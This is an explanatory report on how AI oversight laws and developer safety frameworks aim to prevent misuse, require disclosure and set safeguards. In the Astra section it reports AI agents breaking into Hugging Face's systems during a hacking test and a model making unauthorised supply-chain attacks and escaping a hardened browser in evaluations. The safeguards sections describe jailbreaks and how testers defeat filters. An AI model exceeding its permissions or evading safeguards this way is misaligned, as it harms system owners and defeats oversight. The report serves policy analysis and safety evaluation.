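# The goals of AI oversight frameworks: preventing misuse, developer transparency, security testing and monitoring high-risk systems

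## What are AI oversight frameworks, and what are they for?

An AI oversight framework is a law, order, code or formal agreement that sets duties for those who build or use artificial intelligence. Most date from after 2022, when ChatGPT brought a mass public general-purpose AI, software that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. By December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois had enacted binding frameworks, while the US federal government relied mainly on voluntary cooperation with AI companies.

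The frameworks differ in scope and in how binding they are, but they have similar goals. Governments want to prevent people from misusing AI models, learn what developers know about their own products, find dangerous abilities before release, and monitor systems whose errors can cause serious harm. Many frameworks add a fifth goal, incident reporting.

### Rules about models and rules about uses

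A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that is produced by training and turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The company that trains the model is the developer (EU law says "provider"). A rule about models sets out what the developer must do before and after release, such as testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A rule about uses applies to a particular kind of decision, such as ranking job applicants. It binds both the company that builds the ranking system and the employer that uses it, who is called the deployer. A bank that uses software to score borrowers or a hospital that uses it to sort patients is also a deployer, and rules about uses bind it whether the software uses the newest model or a much older and smaller one.

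The case for separate rules about models is that dangerous abilities originate in the models themselves. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires its abilities in training and passes them on to every product that other companies build on it. Because one model serves so many purposes, examining a single product can't reveal the whole danger. In their example, the developer's choice of training data and safety tuning decides whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children. If it can, users can produce it wherever the model is available.

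However, rules about models leave much uncovered. A hiring tool can discriminate without containing a frontier model, and whether it does depends partly on how the employer uses its scores. Sexton (2026) adds in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that software agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which give a model control over a computer, are systems built around models, so rules for models alone do not cover them. Such rules also do not cover the scams and faked images that people make with ordinary AI. For those, Sexton favours laws that punish the person responsible, such as the US Take It Down Act on intimate images.

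Governments outside the United States and China have mostly regulated how AI systems are used rather than what they can do. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that their prohibitions concern uses nearly four times as often as capabilities. This choice is understandable, because these governments cannot license or tax the companies that train the leading models, but it means that authorities can usually act only after someone has been harmed.

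### The main frameworks

The EU AI Act covers both AI models and their uses. As a regulation, it directly binds companies in every member state, as well as foreign companies that sell AI there. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and its duties apply in stages. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A July 2026 amendment, which the National Law Review describes as the first substantive change to the act, delayed those on high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing until 2 December 2027.

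The act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. It states these duties broadly, and the details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, legislators left the details to a code because the technology was so young. Developers may choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in the act bind them either way.

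California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US statute on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that states which dangers they test for and what they will do about them.

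New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The resulting amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revised statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it.

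Illinois came third with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2028. From that date, they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires.

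President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs federal agencies and puts no duty on AI companies. It gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers, who can give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

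Korea's AI Basic Act, binding since 22 January 2026, supports the country's AI industry and places duties on companies. Like the EU's act, it covers both uses of AI and models. It has rules for "high-impact" AI, the Korean term for high-risk systems, and separate safety duties for systems trained with a very large amount of computation.

### Five goals and the harms they answer

Preventing misuse means stopping people from using a model to cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who has access to it.

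Disclosure gives customers and the government information that only the developer may have, such as results from its own tests showing that a model gives dangerous help. The California legislature gave this reason in the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

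Testing is meant to find dangerous abilities before release, so that users are not the first to discover them. Monitoring protects people such as job applicants, borrowers and patients when a system that passed its tests fails in daily use. Incident reporting is meant to prevent repeated failures, since companies cannot learn from a failure that a competitor hides.

None of the five works well alone. Testing produces facts about a model, disclosure passes them to people outside the company, safeguards are based on them, and monitoring and incident reports correct them once people are using the model. Anthropic's Mythos model went through much of this sequence in the spring of 2026. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself, so Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access only to a limited set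 of vetted organisations. The news led the White House to consider government review of models before release, which eventually resulted in Executive Order 14409. However, CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to hold the model back, and that another company might have decided differently.

When one link is missing, the others lose much of their value. Engineers who design a filter without test results have to guess which dangers it should guard against. A hospital can't use a company's test results to secure its network if the company never shares them. Schwab and colleagues found a similar gap in most of the places they studied. Governments had set up bodies to evaluate AI, but almost none of these bodies had the power to act on their findings. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the sample were binding law.

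### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The American state laws concentrate on very large harms. Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
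- the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. All three states exclude information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook creates no catastrophic risk under the definition. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government.

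The statutes count serious injuries as well as deaths, so their threshold is easier to reach than the 50 deaths that CSIS and others describe. But the harm must come from a "single incident", which makes the threshold harder to reach. If a model helps thousands of fraudsters each steal a little, the losses do not legally count as a catastrophe, however large the total. A cyberattack also seems to count only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, the definition excludes an attack on a power grid that a human hacker directs step by step with a model's help. This gap is odd because Mythos alarmed the White House with its skill at hacking.

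The EU's term, systemic risk, is broader. The AI Act defines it as a risk that comes from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect may follow from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of victims. CSIS finds that the Code of Practice accordingly covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which none of the American bills in its study cover.

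A fixed number of casualties provides some certainty, but that certainty is limited because nobody can tell before release whether an attack would injure forty people or sixty. The European wording avoids false precision and leaves the regulator more to interpret. In practice, a developer that sells in both markets must examine more kinds of risk for Europe than for the United States.

### Who is covered

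Most of these laws identify the models they cover by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations. The American states chose 10^26, ten times as many. That figure comes from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force.

| Framework | Who or what it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models from about 10^23 operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy |
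| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Models from 10^25 operations, and others that the EU designates | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier developers | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Basic report on each new model, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois, large frontier developers | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included | All of the above, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
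| Executive Order 14409 | Models that the director of the National Security Agency designates for their cyber abilities | None; developers may offer early access |

SB 53 applies its lighter duties to every frontier developer regardless of revenue, although CSIS describes the law as covering only developers above the revenue threshold. Revenue is also an odd measure of size for this industry, because a young company with billions in investment and few sales could train one of the strongest models in the world and still face only the lighter duties.

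### Is computation a good measure of danger?

The main advantage of a computation threshold is that a company can tell before training a model whether the law will cover it. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and to consider, among other things, whether companies can tell this in advance, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test of dangerous abilities fails the first of these criteria because it requires a trained model. Computation also tracks ability fairly well across the field, at least at any one time, and because it is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to allow for changes to the measure itself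 as well as the number.

However, the computation used to train a model doesn't directly measure the danger, which comes from the model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was strong enough to worry American legislators, although it reportedly cost about $6 million to train. CSIS notes that the experiments leading up to it seem to have cost far more. New York's lawmakers tried to cover such models with a rule for distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, but later dropped it.

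Newsom had made the same objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter predecessor of SB 53. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, more specialised ones became as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds the revenue test for its main duties. An early draft would have let the state's attorney general propose adding smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but the final law omits that provision. The legislature does acknowledge in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law.

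The compute threshold also becomes less useful over time. Sexton cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that 239 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. A law written for a handful of frontier companies would then cover many more, while better training methods let small but capable models stay below the threshold.

Computation is also harder to verify than its defenders hope. Sexton and CSIS both rely on Epoch AI, but Sexton counts at least 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, while CSIS counts about 18 as of May 2026. Only three of the models CSIS counts exceed 10^26, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS concludes that the state laws would in practice reach just these two companies, but the list can't support that conclusion. It includes no Anthropic model above 10^26, even though the company had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release a month earlier.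 These figures are outsiders' estimates, and a model's absence from them is weak evidence that it falls below the threshold.

Sexton would prefer definitions based on capability, with the federal government deciding which models qualify. The EU partly follows this approach. Its threshold works as a presumption, and the authorities can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Executive Order 14409 relies entirely on capability and does not mention computation. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of cyber abilities. This measures danger more directly, but it has drawbacks. A developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies, the public cannot check the answer, and a model with alarming knowledge of biology but modest skill at hacking would not qualify. The EU's approach seems the most sensible of the three,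 since companies can still plan around a number and regulators can still deal with another model like DeepSeek's.

### Agreement on methods, disagreement on scope

The broadest comparison of these frameworks, by CSIS, covers nine texts through June 2026. Six are American state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and two that were still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that 20 AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a model law that Anthropic proposed.

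CSIS found that all nine texts require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess the risks of their models, and take steps to reduce those risks. Every text except Anthropic's also requires security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. Most protect employees who report dangers.

The frameworks differ in which companies, models and harms they cover. SB 1047 would have applied to operators of computing clusters as well as developers, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. The EU's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any of the states' do. Whether to require outside evaluation is also unsettled. Legislators in both California and New York included this requirement in their bills and then removed it.

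The CSIS study gets some details of the statutes wrong. It gives January 2027 as the start date for SB 53, but that is when the first annual reports by California's own agencies are due. It also gives a longer deadline for reporting incidents in Illinois than the act allows. These errors do not affect the overall pattern.

The agreement among the nine frameworks is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently. CSIS attributes it to "coevolution": the same companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led work on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to write both the code and the California Report. The bills also became more alike as they lost their most contested provisions, such as SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut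 a model down completely. The four common duties are those that both industry and legislators could accept, and most leading developers had already adopted something similar, which makes them a practical starting point for a federal law. CSIS doubts that they are enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind the American laws comes largely from the California Report. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The final version appeared in June 2025. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" but did not endorse any bill.

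Its argument starts from a lack of knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues found the industry opaque in important respects, including where training data comes from, how companies test their models before release and what happens to users afterwards. The science of evaluating AI was also immature. Governments that write detailed technical rules this early will probably get them wrong, and early choices are hard to undo, as Bommasani and colleagues show from the history of the internet. But if governments wait for proof of harm, they may act too late, since some possible harms are irreversible. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a later study of how California is carrying out its law, calls this an "evidence dilemma".

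The report's proposed solution is to make rules that produce evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state would trust them to design their own methods of managing risk. In return, they would have to publish those methods and their findings, and other people would need the means to check them. For this the report recommends independent evaluators with legal protection for their work, safeguards for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. The state could then use what it learns to tighten or loosen the rules. The report also counts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, and would have lawmakers act on them rather than wait for a record of injuries.

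One objection is that this approach relies on companies whose interests differ from the public's, and that the evidence it gathers comes too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. How well the approach meets this objection depends on the strength of its checks, and those in SB 53 are weaker than those in the report that inspired it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and sets up incident reporting, but it doesn't require independent evaluation. Large developers need only describe how they use outside assessors and state how far any took part in assessing a new model, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The annual audit in Illinois goes further, but it checks whether a company has met the law's requirements, including following its own safety framework, and an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without concluding that the model is safe.

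## What must developers do to prevent misuse?

The laws on frontier models leave most of the work of preventing misuse to developers, who must write a safety framework and follow it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

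### From a named danger to a decision on release

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer names a danger, such as a biological weapon, and defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that danger much more likely. The developer tests each new model against the threshold and, if the model reaches it, applies the safeguards promised for that level. It then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

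Tests are often inconclusive, so much depends on how a company responds to uncertainty. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards even though nobody had shown that the models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the developers added the safeguards because testing could not rule this out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it lets a well-funded team develop a new weapon, with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be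 only hundreds. At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises filters, controls on who can use the model without filters, continual testing for weaknesses, and security against theft. At the higher one, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of request.

The other two thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. None of the policy's thresholds covers hacking, although Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability. The published thresholds are therefore an incomplete guide to when the company will withhold a model. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents.

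### One threshold followed through: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has a threshold for hacking, and one of its models crossed it in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release, because a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself is dangerous even before customers use it.

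A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks;
- given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High. Without waiting for a firm result, OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new standard.

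The company was also recovering from a separate failure, in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down, including a two-week pause in one kind of training. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new precautions, added roughly 20 percent to the computation being monitored.

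By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on these, and during the test it discovered and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

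OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can halt a task. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Outsiders can follow most of this sequence, but not the last step. OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, but gave no figure for the remaining risk or for the level of risk it would have refused to accept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice", and the Astra release did not clarify this.

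Later evidence also complicated one of OpenAI's assurances. A Critical model could do damage without a malicious user, so the company had tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in its simulations Astra made unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests measured different things, so both results can be correct, but OpenAI's test was evidently too narrow to show that Astra generally stays within its permissions.

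### What the law requires in a framework

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses its capability thresholds, how it chooses safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the developer's use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights, its response to serious incidents, and the internal governance that ensures the company follows its own rules. The developer must review the framework every year, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*.

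The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. Developers that sign it must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable tiers of risk, normally in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that their models have not yet reached. For each tier, they must state what safeguards they will apply and estimate when their models will reach the next one. They must leave a margin for error and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

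Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets an acceptable level of risk. The Code requires developers to write their own criteria and justify them to the EU's AI Office, while SB 53 does not require them to state an acceptable level at all. A developer violates SB 53 if it ignores its own framework, but a vague framework is hard to violate. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but neither ban became law.

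Leaving the acceptable level of risk open is defensible, because no one can yet measure the probability that a given model will contribute to a catastrophe. A legal limit such as one in a million would therefore be impossible to check. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants can set such limits because they have decades of failure data. But without a legal limit, the decision rests with a company that earns money from releasing the model and can rewrite its framework when its promises become inconvenient.

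Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. OpenAI has kept a similar option. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

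The argument is serious, since a pause by one company does little if a competitor sells an equally dangerous model. However, every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, no threshold binds any of them. Anthropic has kept some restraints. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with others, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's public mission, must both approve. These checks are internal, and Anthropic itself concludes that outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers would be the best way to apply its recommendations.

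### The layers of safeguards

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several in the hope that if an attack gets past one, the next will stop it. GovAI's 2026 report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* distinguishes safeguards that change the model itself, through the data it learns from and later training, from those applied to its deployment, such as monitoring and access controls.

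**Trained refusal.** Developers train the model to recognise and decline harmful requests. This stops people who simply ask, and it works wherever the model runs. It is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around the training, and to users who divide a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes a stricter test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. All of these results are for the model without the other layers.

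**Filters on inputs and outputs.** Filters, or classifiers, are separate AI models that check what the user writes and what the main model produces. They can catch an answer the main model should have refused, and engineers can update them in response to a new jailbreak without retraining the main model. In plans Anthropic published in 2024, one filter would score an answer while the model was still writing it, and slower, more capable filters would examine the text afterwards. Filters have trouble with disguised language and with knowledge that has both good and bad uses. For example, the owner of a piece of software and an attacker would ask for help finding its flaws in much the same words, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker will also block some of the owner's work.

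**Action against accounts.** A developer can look at a user's behaviour over weeks and restrict or close the account. This layer is best suited to catching people who spread a project over many conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra refusing a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high risk. However, the developer may spot the pattern only after the user has the answers, and someone who loses an account can open another.

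**Identity checks.** A ban is harder to escape when the company knows who the customer is. Banks have long had to verify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls on governments to extend such rules to AI. Providers would check who is obtaining very large amounts of computing power or special access to dangerous capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access. Checks by sellers of computing power matter because a person who runs a model on rented machines has no account with its developer. But verifying a customer's identity does little to establish their intentions, and criminals can use stolen identities or front companies.

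**Access for approved users only.** The strictest layer limits the most dangerous abilities to people the developer has vetted. Anthropic first did this with Mythos, which it kept from general release for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes how Anthropic split the product in June 2026 into Claude Fable 5, which went to the public, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model without the strict safeguards on biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a similar plan for institutions working on defence against biological threats. Unlike a filter, vetting can give defenders a tool that the public lacks. It fails if an approved user is dishonest or careless with a password, and its protection lasts only until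 a competitor releases an equally capable model.

### Why model weights need protection

Most of these layers run on the developer's own computers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without filters, accounts or identity checks. The copied model keeps its trained refusals, but a modest amount of further training can remove them. One theft therefore defeats almost every safeguard, and the developer can't undo it because the thief can make more copies.

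Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is lawfully in the same position. Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, may still help there. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on open-weight models for protein research and did little damage to their other abilities, but that further training could restore what the filtering had removed.

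The security rules for model weights are loose given the stakes. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its security practices for unreleased weights but sets no standard for them. Signatories of the EU's Code must name the attackers they intend to withstand, including at least non-state outsiders and company insiders. Neither text requires protection against the strongest intelligence services.

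Companies describe their security measures in some detail. Anthropic's plans from 2024 include approval by more than one person for access to the weights, permissions that expire, and decoy files that trigger an alarm when opened. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and tightened access to them. Readers cannot tell from such lists which attackers the measures would stop.

A five-level scale from the research organisation RAND is more useful for that purpose. At the fourth level, a company could withstand most operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Anthropic recommends roughly this level to the whole industry for models that could help a well-funded team create a new weapon. For its own models, it promises only protections at least as strong as the ones it already has. In May 2025 it had narrowed that standard by excluding sophisticated insiders and employees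 working under pressure from a foreign state. Anthropic is open about the difference between its recommendation and its promise, but the binding promise does not cover the attackers most able to use a stolen model.

### Rules against the misuse itself

Some laws bypass the model and prohibit what people do with it. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned a list of practices outright. They include:

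- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified disadvantages;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
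- reading employees' or students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The rules also ban police from using live face recognition in public, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. Those likely to break these rules are employers, companies and public authorities, and the harm is usually to people's rights rather than their lives. The safeguards in a frontier developer's framework would stop few of these practices, since many need only an ordinary model and a database.

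Lawmakers have responded to sexual deepfakes, fake images that show real people naked or in sexual acts, with laws aimed at individuals. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain also punishes people who create such images, even if no one else sees them. The EU's July 2026 amendment extended the list of banned practices to AI systems that make such images without consent or make sexual images of children. Unlike a law against publication, this ban applies to the companies behind "nudifying" apps.

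Executive Order 14409 also contains an instruction to prosecutors aimed at people who misuse AI, and it places no matching duty on developers. This approach does not restrict honest users, and it applies equally to models below every computation threshold. But it relies on fear of punishment after the event, which may deter someone who wants to humiliate a classmate but has less effect on a hacker in a country that will not extradite, and none on a person willing to die in an attack with a biological weapon. For the gravest harms, Microsoft wants legislators to go further and set legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities. Governments would get the authority in advance to demand tests and safeguards and, if necessary, to restrict a developer's access to computing power.

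### How well safeguards hold

The best measure so far of how well safeguards work is the effort skilled testers need to break them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they had examined. But between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours.

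Several hours of expert work is a real obstacle for novices, who are the main concern of the weapons thresholds, but a small one for professionals. The first person to find a jailbreak can also share it with others. Automation may make hours of human effort a less useful measure of safeguards' strength. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique triggers many alarms while it runs, so a developer that monitors accounts over time is more likely to stop it than one that checks each exchange separately.

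One developer's results are still hard to compare with another's, because a count of jailbreaks gives the same weight to a trick that yields a rude joke as to one that yields help with a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a common scale in November 2026. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Software engineers already grade security flaws in a similar way.

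Outside testers have found safeguards inadequate, and so has at least one developer, Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson's article conflates this pause, which has no fixed end, with a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay.

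The decision is strong evidence that the filters are weak, because Anthropic loses revenue by admitting the problem. It also shows a developer holding models back when a safety framework is supposed to make it do so. But Anthropic set this standard itself. Its written policy requires only that filters be at least as robust as its first generation, and no law obliges a competitor with equally weak filters to wait. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, but the institute is not seeking to make its recommendations compulsory. Amodei wants Congress to go further and let CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI, decide when a developer must pause.

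## What must developers disclose, and to whom?

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its misuse filters were inadequate. Disclosure rules exist because another developer in the same position might not. The rules serve four audiences: the public, regulators, companies that build products on a model, and the people who use those products. California and New York direct most of the information to the public, while the EU directs most of it to the regulator and requires far more detail.

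| Subject | California and New York | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Give it to the AI Office; publish a summary if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Report on a new model | Publish it by the time of release | Give it to the AI Office by the time of release; publish a summary on the same condition |
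| Risks from internal use | Send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No separate report; describe internal use in the model report |
| Training data | Nothing in these two laws; California has a separate law | Publish a summary |
| Technical documentation | None | Give it to companies that build on the model, and to the AI Office on request |
| Notice to users | Nothing in these two laws | Identify chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-made content |

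### Documents for the public

If a large developer materially changes its published safety framework, California's SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. New York sets the same deadline, but its wording on what a framework must contain is stricter. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The text from the New York State Senate requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, which could help the state reject a framework that contains only general aims. Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

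Both states also require a report on each new model and on each substantially modified version. Every frontier developer must give its website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses. Large developers must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
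- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps they took to follow their safety framework.

A developer can use a longer document, such as a system card like the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, as the report if it contains all of this.

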